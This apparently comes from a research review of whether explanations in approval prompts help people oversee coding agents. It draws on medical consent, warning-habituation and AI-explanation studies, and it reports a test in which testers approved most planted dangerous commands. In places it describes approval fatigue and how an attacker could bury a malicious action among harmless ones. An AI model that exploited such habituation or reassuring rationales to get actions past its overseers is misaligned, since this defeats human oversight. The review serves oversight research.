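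Schwartz and Woloshin later tested whether a short explanation would improve the box, in a trial with 2,944 people. Some people read a note about drugs that improve a test result, such as cholesterol, without proof that they prevent illness. Among those who read it, 71% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks over the one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who did not. A similar note about the safety of newly approved drugs raised the share who chose an equally effective older drug from 34% to 53%. These general notes resemble a fixed risk summary, and they improved choices when people read them next to figures for the particular drugs.

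The participants were answering a survey and did not have to take the drug they chose. Schwartz and Woloshin also declare that they co-founded a company, Informulary, and own shares in it. There is less independent evidence. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that only two small trials of fact boxes were found for a guideline on health information. Both had positive results, but the guideline made no clear recommendation.

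The FDA responded to the early trials by saying it needed another three to five years to study the evidence. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026), by Wang, Davis and colleagues, including Woloshin, still calls for regulators to put benefits and harms side by side. The official leaflet for Abilify still lists side effects without giving the likelihood that the drug will help.

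### When the right choice depends on the patient

One of the two heartburn drugs was better, but many medical decisions have no single right answer. Near the end of life, for example, one patient may want to live as long as possible, while another prefers to be comfortable. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites for these decisions. They set out the options, often including no treatment, with the benefits and harms of each, and help patients work out what matters most to them.

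Cochrane's 2024 review *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* combines 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Decision aids raised knowledge test scores by about 12 points out of 100, and people who used them were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. The reviewers rate the evidence for both effects as highly certain.

The reviewers also report that people with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40 patients in 100 made such a choice under usual care, about 70 would with an aid. The reviewers are only moderately confident in this result because just 21 of the 209 trials contributed to it. The comparison also somewhat favors decision aids, since "usual care" could mean a general leaflet or no information at all. People who used an aid regretted their decisions about as often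 as people who didn't.

The same standard suits approval prompts, where the right answer also depends on what the user wants.

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed 33 articles on exercises that help people apply their own priorities to the facts, such as ranking the features of a treatment or listing pros and cons. The share of choices that clashed with the person's values was 4 percentage points lower with these exercises than with no exercise or only a suggestion to think about one's values. In the method with the best results, patients rate how much each feature matters to them and a program calculates which option fits best.

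Patients may not notice when an exercise meant to clarify their values helps them. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) found that one such exercise brought patients' choices closer to their values but did not make them feel clearer about those values. Asking approvers whether a prompt is helpful could therefore be as misleading as asking whether they read it.

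### Absolute numbers and a comparison

Schwartz and Woloshin cite an advertisement claiming that the drug Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". This is a relative risk, which compares the chance of a stroke with and without the drug. The absolute risk, a patient's actual chance of a stroke, fell from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years. Both descriptions are accurate, but patients need the absolute figures to see how likely they are to benefit.

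Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, compared absolute and relative risks in a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers were told that 19 in 100 people who ate few mushrooms had the condition, compared with 9 in 100 who ate more. Others were told only that eating more mushrooms lowered the chances by 50%. Among the 1,093 readers who answered a survey afterwards, those who had seen the absolute numbers usually remembered them exactly. Readers of the other version estimated the same numbers. The medians of their estimates, 17 and 9, were close to the correct figures, but an individual reader's estimate was typically off by 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower one. The absolute numbers did not make the story seem duller or harder to understand.

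People can be expected to remember a number better than they can guess it. Earlier experiments that Farmer and colleagues cite are more revealing, because they show that the format can change decisions. In one experiment with hypothetical scenarios, 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read about its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% did when the same benefit was given in absolute terms. Doctors were affected too. In another experiment, 94% of them agreed that a drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% of those who saw the absolute reduction.

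Absolute numbers still need something to compare them with. In the published Abilify trials, 25% of patients on the drug developed akathisia, but so did 4% of those on placebo. A leaflet that gave only the first figure would overstate the drug's effect, because some of those cases would have happened anyway. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports a randomised survey on this problem, which compared standard leaflets with three alternatives, two of them versions of the Drug Facts Box. The survey found that the alternatives helped people understand side effects.

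A consequence statement for the branch deletion could use the same layout, with refusal in place of the placebo:

| | Allow | Refuse | Delete only branches whose work exists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches deleted from the server | 14 | 0 | 11 |
| Deleted branches whose work exists nowhere else | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Branches still to sort out | 0 | 14 | 3 |

With this table, approvers can see that if they refuse, they only miss out on some tidying up. They still have to decide whether the three unique branches matter. These medical studies did not test such a table on approvers, and it would take longer to read than one sentence.

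### Who writes the explanation

Much of what patients read about a drug comes from the company that sells it. Drug companies draft the official label, which the regulator then reviews and approves. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that the approved labels of new cancer drugs still included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had considered important. They also describe a press release for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which announced a 27% reduction in clinical decline. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, but the company didn't mention the size of the scale. News stories then repeated the percentage.

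Doctors have less to gain from a particular treatment than its manufacturer does, but their explanations aren't neutral either. Menon and colleagues point out that a doctor may reach a diagnosis partly by intuition and then give the patient a tidier line of reasoning to justify it. Doctors also often try to persuade patients to accept the treatment they recommend. Patients have some protection because they can ask questions, and because law and professional norms govern what doctors tell them. But 10% of the patients in the Canadian consent study said they had been afraid to ask.

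A hospital can also have a language model write or simplify a consent form. Wang and colleagues think that such models may explain complex medical information more accessibly, but they warn that the models tend to overstate their confidence. A hospital would therefore need to check that the form is accurate and omits nothing important, as well as whether patients understand it. High comprehension scores wouldn't be enough, because if the model leaves out a serious risk and the questionnaire covers only what is in the form, patients could answer every question correctly and still not know about the risk.

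However, a model in this role has no stake in whether the patient agrees to surgery, although its draft may contain mistakes or a slant from its sources. A doctor can also compare the draft with the original once, before thousands of patients read it. An agent that asks for approval is more like the drug company, because it is explaining its own proposal and the answer determines whether it can continue with its task. But it has no regulator, and it writes a new explanation each time, usually with nobody to check the text before the approver sees it. Even excellent results for model-written consent forms would therefore be weak evidence about model-written rationales.

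### One operation or a hundred commands

The medical evidence comes from decisions that people make rarely and take seriously. A patient considering a trial or an operation can usually take the papers home and talk to the staff. Someone approving a shell command has a few seconds and may have only the agent to ask.

Cochrane's reviewers found that using a decision aid during a consultation made it 1.5 minutes longer on average, which is a short time by medical standards. But an approver who spent an extra 1.5 minutes on each of 60 prompts a day would spend an extra hour and a half. Most people would start skipping the text long before that, much as clinicians learn to click past the alerts in their software.

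The same problem is beginning to appear in hospitals, where one patient's care may now involve dozens of AI tools. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* criticizes a proposal to sort these tools by whether patients should give consent, receive a notice, or be told nothing. Its main objection resembles Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about accumulating disclosures, and it adds that patients can't judge the tools' risks or opt out of those the hospital needs in order to operate. It recommends that a competent intermediary evaluate the tools on patients' behalf, though it acknowledges that suitable intermediaries don't yet exist in healthcare. It also concedes that its argument rests largely on an analogy with privacy policies, because there is almost no research on whether patients understand notices about AI tools or use the right to opt out.

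Menon and colleagues suggest the less drastic response of giving more detail when the risk is higher. A harness could show a full comparison before the agent deletes shared work and a single line before it runs a test suite. This keeps reading time down, but only if the software can recognise which actions are serious.

The medical findings apply most directly to the few decisions about an agent that resemble consent to treatment. When a user switches on auto mode, or tells Claude Code not to ask again about commands of a certain form, one click can cover hundreds of later actions, so it is reasonable to spend several minutes on the decision. The user could see how often similar permissions have led to lost files, compared with the rate for people who kept the prompts, and could say which folders and branches matter most. The harness could then apply those answers to each later command.

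## What happens to attention when requests repeat?

A clear prompt does no good if the approver has stopped reading by the fiftieth request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity regard "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of approving actions one at a time. The term covers approvers who stop reading because the prompt has become too familiar to notice, because they are tired, or because they have found that reading isn't worth the time. A brighter prompt might help with familiarity, but not with the other two causes.

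### Habituation, tiredness and reasonable inattention

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition, which excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. When biologists repeatedly tap the side of a dish of tiny worms, the worms gradually stop backing away. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* explains that a new or unpleasant stimulus restores the response at once if the worms have habituated, while fatigue wears off only with time. Similarly, an approver who skims sixty routine prompts but looks up when the screen turns red has habituated, while one who doesn't react to the red screen either is probably tired.

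Habituation is involuntary. In an appendix to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that it happens without conscious awareness, so people can't reliably report it. They distinguish it from habit, which is a learned action such as pressing "yes" as soon as a box appears. An approver can easily have both problems.

Inattention can also be reasonable. If hundreds of prompts in a row were harmless, skipping the next one could be a sensible use of time. Changing how the prompts look or giving the person more rest wouldn't alter that. The prompts would have to become more informative, or the harmless ones rarer.

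### Consent dialogs, browser warnings and clinical alerts

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suspected that years of licence agreements had taught people to accept anything in that format. If so, people carry their inattention from one product to the next, and a new user of an agent may ignore its approval prompts from the first day.

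*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25 million real browser warnings. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites, which challenged the belief that nobody reads such warnings. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, users clicked through 33% of warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. One possible reason for the gap is that Firefox saved a user's exception by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit.

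Chrome users were quickest to dismiss the warnings they saw most often:

| Reason for Chrome's identity warning | Share of these warnings | Users clicked through | Time by which they had clicked through about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown certificate issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name doesn't match | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

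Akhawe and Felt read the times as a sign of warning fatigue. But identity warnings were often false alarms caused by badly configured websites, so ignoring them could also be rational. Warnings about malicious sites were almost always correct, and most people obeyed them.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain imaging to observe habituation more directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, they found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

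Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes every day for five days. Participants saw some warnings in the same form every time and others with a changing colour, symbol or animation. On average, their eyes rested on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. The researchers mixed in new images every day to separate habituation from general tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

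They then tested whether this affects what people do. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They saw fewer than five warnings a day, and at first they refused 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%.

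After the trial, the students still understood the risk. They rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the safe ones. A prompt that people understand can therefore still fail within three weeks, even when they see only five a day.

Some of the decline may have been reasonable inattention, since nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app. But that was true in both groups, so it can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. Changing a warning's appearance adds no information about the app, so habituation is the most plausible reason for the gap.

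Evidence from clinical alerts points more towards reasonable inattention. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Their software typically gave each of them more than 4,000 reminders a year about things like vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

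Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders, expecting acceptance to start high and then fall if clinicians were becoming desensitised. Only the reminder for a seasonal flu vaccine followed that pattern, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians may already have been used to the format because the new reminders arrived among thousands of others. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

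Clinicians often have good reasons to override an alert, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that they missed something. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. An approval prompt always interrupts a task, and the user usually wants it to continue.

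### When is a prompt worth reading?

A simple inequality shows when inattention is reasonable. Checking a prompt pays when

**q × d × L > c**

where *q* is the chance that the action is harmful, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the harm, *L* is the loss that refusing would avoid, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose one prompt in 500 is dangerous and reading a prompt carefully takes 30 seconds. The approver then spends 4 hours and 10 minutes reading for each dangerous prompt they meet. If they spot the danger only half the time, they spend 8 hours and 20 minutes for each dangerous action they stop. Reading everything is therefore worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would take longer than that to fix. Deleting two colleagues' work from last week could easily take that long to fix, but overwriting a scratch file wouldn't.

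Approvers don't know *q*, and their experience can mislead them. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, a person who approves 200 prompts without reading them has about a 67% chance of meeting no dangerous ones. After a few days, most people who do this would conclude that approving without reading is safe. They may also underestimate *L* if the loss falls on somebody else, as when an agent deletes a colleague's branch.

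The text in a prompt can make checking more worthwhile by lowering *c* or raising *d*. Reading `python3 setup.py` takes a second but reveals nothing about the code in the file, so *d* is close to zero. For the branch deletion, a careful approver could spend minutes running Git commands to find out whether any work exists only on the server. A consequence statement that gives the answer reduces that check to seconds. A model-written rationale is just as quick to read, but it raises *d* only if it differs between harmful and harmless actions. If the agent always describes its action as safe and necessary, the approver learns nothing from reading that again.

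The inequality treats each prompt separately, but checking one prompt can leave less attention for the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 mostly difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 prompts, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt until reliability reaches 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent only the riskiest 64% of actions to the reviewer, 42% got through, even though the software wrongly allowed some dangerous actions. These results depend on an assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people, but they show how extra prompts could make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit the same effect by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones.

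Well-placed checks can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to pause an agent by weighing the time people spend confirming steps against the time they would lose redoing work after an error. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these pauses than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred the pauses. The time saved was on mistakes that people could fix, so the result doesn't show that they would catch an irreversible one.

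### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of attention to approval prompts. The company paid a research vendor to recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

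Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, which judges actions without reading the agent's own explanations, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
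| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 86.4% of the unsafe commands, compared with 11.0% for the classifier. Adding the testers to the classifier would barely have helped, because they caught only six commands that it missed. Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmless commands the testers blocked in this test, or what share the classifier would have blocked.

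Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, although tiredness would produce the same pattern. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

Repetition within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it appeared early. Some may have already been inattentive after years of similar dialogs. Others may not have understood the command, or may have understood it and not cared, since they were working in somebody else's test environment and had nothing of their own to lose (*L* in the inequality was close to zero).

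Earlier research suggests this last problem can be large. Akhawe and Felt found that 33% of real users clicked through a Firefox warning, while 55% to 80% of participants did so in laboratory studies of a slightly older version. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Changes to the warning may explain some of the gap, but Akhawe and Felt attribute part of it to the artificial setting.

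People can also do much better when approval is their main job. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan asked volunteers to supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Those who approved actions one at a time allowed 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond what the agent should have done (40.3%). That rate is still poor, but it is less than half the rate among Anthropic's testers. The actions also differed, so the gap doesn't reflect motivation alone.

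Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. It says teams using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

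Anthropic didn't compare different kinds of explanation, which is the most important limit for choosing between them. Every tester saw the same kind of prompt, so the 13.6% figure doesn't show whether better text, or no text, would have helped.

In Anthropic's usage data from real projects, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so people do read some of what an agent writes. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and determine much more of the result. Rejecting a plan can also mean asking for a better one, while most permission prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much of the 97% is careless approval.

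Many users have stopped seeing prompts for most commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the file-damage reports they collected, and they conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. If they are right, a prompt's failure rate understates the damage it does, because the rate leaves out people who turned prompts off altogether.

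Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may come partly from who uses each mode and what they use it for. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged.

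### What happens on real projects

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a decline in attention among people who review code written by agents. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such contributions to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of contributions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

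Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, in which case more approvals would be justified. The fall in comments fits either explanation, because good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Code review is also slower than answering a permission prompt. The typical contribution waited hours for a review, and even experienced reviewers approved fewer than half.

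In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied permission prompts by interviewing 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveying 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

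The interviews suggest several reasons why attention drops. One person had worried about permissions but "stopped caring" after many similar requests, which sounds like either habituation or reasonable inattention. Another found careful reading exhausting. A third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool, and a fourth often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Better wording might help the first person, but it wouldn't give the others more time.

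The practitioners also said they save their attention for requests that seem risky. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible response to the inequality if the danger is visible, but it would fail in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, where the request looked ordinary.

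These answers are probably too favourable. People can't observe their own habituation, and those who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most. The 47.7% is better evidence of what people think they do than of what they do, as with the Mexican cardholders who said they read their statements carefully. The declines people admit to are more credible, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is likely higher than a third.

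Salerno and colleagues also warn vendors against treating repeated approval as a preference. Software that learns from past clicks could treat approvals given out of boredom as consent, and stop requesting approval for actions when the user no longer reads the requests.

### Does varied text hold attention longer?

People will probably habituate quickly to a fixed risk summary because it is the same every time. A model-written rationale changes with each action, but there is only weak evidence that new wording alone keeps people reading.

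In Vance and colleagues' field trial, the list of permissions changed from app to app in both groups. Students who saw the lists in a constant design still went from refusing 87% of dangerous apps to refusing 55%. Changing the design slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Vance and colleagues also cite an online experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Once people recognise a dialog, many apparently don't read far enough to notice new wording.

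A model's text varies more than those lists, which drew on a pool of just 17 short phrases. It can also mention the user's own files and instructions, which may be more interesting than a generic warning. But an agent may justify every action in much the same reassuring way, and readers could get used to the style even if no two sentences are identical. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. That reasoning is usually longer than the line in an approval prompt, but the model writes both afresh each time.

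Fixed text may hold attention for longer if people rarely see it. A warning about deleting shared branches would stay fairly new to someone who sees it twice a month, but not to someone who sees it above every shell command. The harness can also change the colour or layout for serious actions without any text from the agent, so if a change of appearance holds attention, that is no reason to prefer the agent's account. Constant redesign would make approvers search for the recipient or the number of files each time. It would probably be better to keep those facts in the same place and change the design only when the stakes are high.

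None of these studies compared fixed summaries, model-written rationales and consequence statements over hundreds of prompts, so it isn't known which would stay effective longest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing approvers with requests that are wrong but harmless, and that software blocks before they take effect. A vendor could use this method to compare the three kinds of text by randomly assigning one to each approver and planting such requests early and late in their work. It would also need to count how many legitimate actions each group refused.

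## Does an AI's explanation help people catch its mistakes?

An approver who reads a prompt carefully still has to judge whether the action is right, and the agent may be best placed to help. It has the user's request, the files it opened and the results of earlier steps, so it can explain how a command relates to the task, which a fixed risk summary can't do. It can also point to evidence. If it writes that a branch was merged on Tuesday and gives the merge's identifier, the approver can look that up in seconds instead of searching the project's history. An explanation could also expose a mistake. If the agent writes that it selected every branch whose name starts with "feature/", a user who asked about old branches can see that it ignored their age.

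These are good reasons to expect explanations to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this by giving people a question, an AI's suggested answer and, in some groups, an explanation. As with approvals, overall accuracy can hide how many mistakes people catch. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions rejected | Total correct |
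|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |

In this invented example, explanations raise accuracy by four points, yet people catch a third fewer mistakes.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised the joint score, and using the AI alone would have raised it further.

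Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. Others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Everyone who had help from the AI saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which consisted of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks.

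On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, seeing an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This didn't happen with the book reviews, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious enough that people learned to rely on it less.

One of the researchers, not the AI, wrote the LSAT arguments, condensing the explanations in a test preparation book and then writing equally polished arguments for the wrong options. So whenever the AI chose a wrong answer, participants saw a good case for it. An agent that has misunderstood its task can produce the same kind of text without intending to deceive.

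Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People agreed less often with these low-confidence suggestions, but their final accuracy didn't improve, possibly because they still had to work out the right answer. Approvers have an easier task in this respect, since they can stop a harmful action without knowing what the agent should have done instead.

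Explanations can also lead people to reject an AI's advice for poor reasons. The McCombs School of Business's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted factors relevant to the task. The participants suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

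### Mazes and certificates

People may accept wrong answers because checking them is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out that checking an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. Reading the AI's explanation for a reading comprehension question, for example, can be about as much work as reading the passage.

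They tested this idea with mazes, which let them vary both kinds of effort. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to understand and when correct answers earned more money. These results fit the inequality for when a prompt is worth reading, because explanations make checking easier and higher pay makes mistakes more costly.

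*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, but if it draws the path, they only have to trace it. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science, which is a proposed solution that is much easier to check than to find. For example, it can take a very long search to discover whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring one link at a time.

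Most explanations in the research don't work like this. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that influenced its prediction, but a judge can't use the list to check whether the prediction is correct. Fok and Weld thought the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only five of the 29 experiments in their table. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 experiments, and in those three, people also did better when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were public, so the results may have influenced their sorting.

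On this account, it largely doesn't matter whether an explanation reports how the AI reached its answer. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze has an exit, even if the AI found the path by luck.

However, a path can prove that the maze has an exit but not that it has none. If the path runs into a wall, the AI's explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Safety claims often have a similar gap. An agent can point to the merge to show that a branch was merged, but it may have nothing to point to that proves no colleague still needs the branch.

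### Explanations written by language models

Highlighted phrases and drawn paths look little like an agent's rationale. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested something closer, written explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and the model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. For each task, three of the four groups also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

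Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as agreement with right ones. This is what we would expect from Fok and Weld's account, because nothing in a table about a student's family and study habits can prove that the student will pass.

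Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis that similarly found that older kinds of explanation often helped people no more than the prediction alone. They also cite an exception, a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations improved decisions.

People may check an AI's suggestions less when they have an explanation because they read the explanation instead. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eyes as they considered an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan itself. They liked the explanations but didn't accept significantly more or fewer suggestions.

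### A field experiment with real proposals

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals submitted to an MIT Solve health competition. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which proposals should advance. They made some decisions without AI help. For others, they saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, either on its own or with a written rationale, which Lane and colleagues call a narrative.

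Evaluators agreed with the AI much more often when they saw its recommendations, with or without a narrative. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of the 2026 version of the study, they agreed about 75% of the time in both cases, compared with 54% when they worked without the AI. The narrative made them especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the first version of the study, adding a narrative made evaluators follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria but made no difference on objective ones. Experts in the competition's work were affected as much as other evaluators.

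Lane and colleagues also measured decision quality by comparing evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the latest version of their study, the AI's recommendation alone improved decisions, but the recommendation with a narrative did not. With the narrative, evaluators rejected more proposals that the experts wanted to advance, and they overrode the AI less often when it was wrong. In the 2025 version, evaluators with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without it. In both versions, adding the narrative to the recommendation brought no improvement.

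The first version also has weak evidence that closer reading helps. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to override its recommendation, particularly when the recommendation came with a narrative. Clicking may have helped them find flaws, or they may have clicked more because they already disagreed. Reading closely also takes time. In an interview for Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts tended to look for proof of the AI's suggestions, usually ended up agreeing, and saved no time.

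Two differences make it risky to apply these results directly to approval prompts. The four experts judged how promising ideas were, whereas whether a command deletes someone's work is often a matter of fact. The narratives also had the most influence when the AI recommended rejection, while an agent's rationale almost always supports going ahead. Lane and colleagues link their result to people's tendency to give negative information more weight, so a rationale for approval could have less influence than one for rejection.

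### An experiment in which explanations helped

The clearest recent benefit comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six of them right and four wrong. Each student saw one of four displays:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Students accepted its right answers | Students corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
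|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved students' performance on both halves of the task, so students weren't simply agreeing with the AI more often. The explanations were also the only display that raised students' scores above the AI's 60%.

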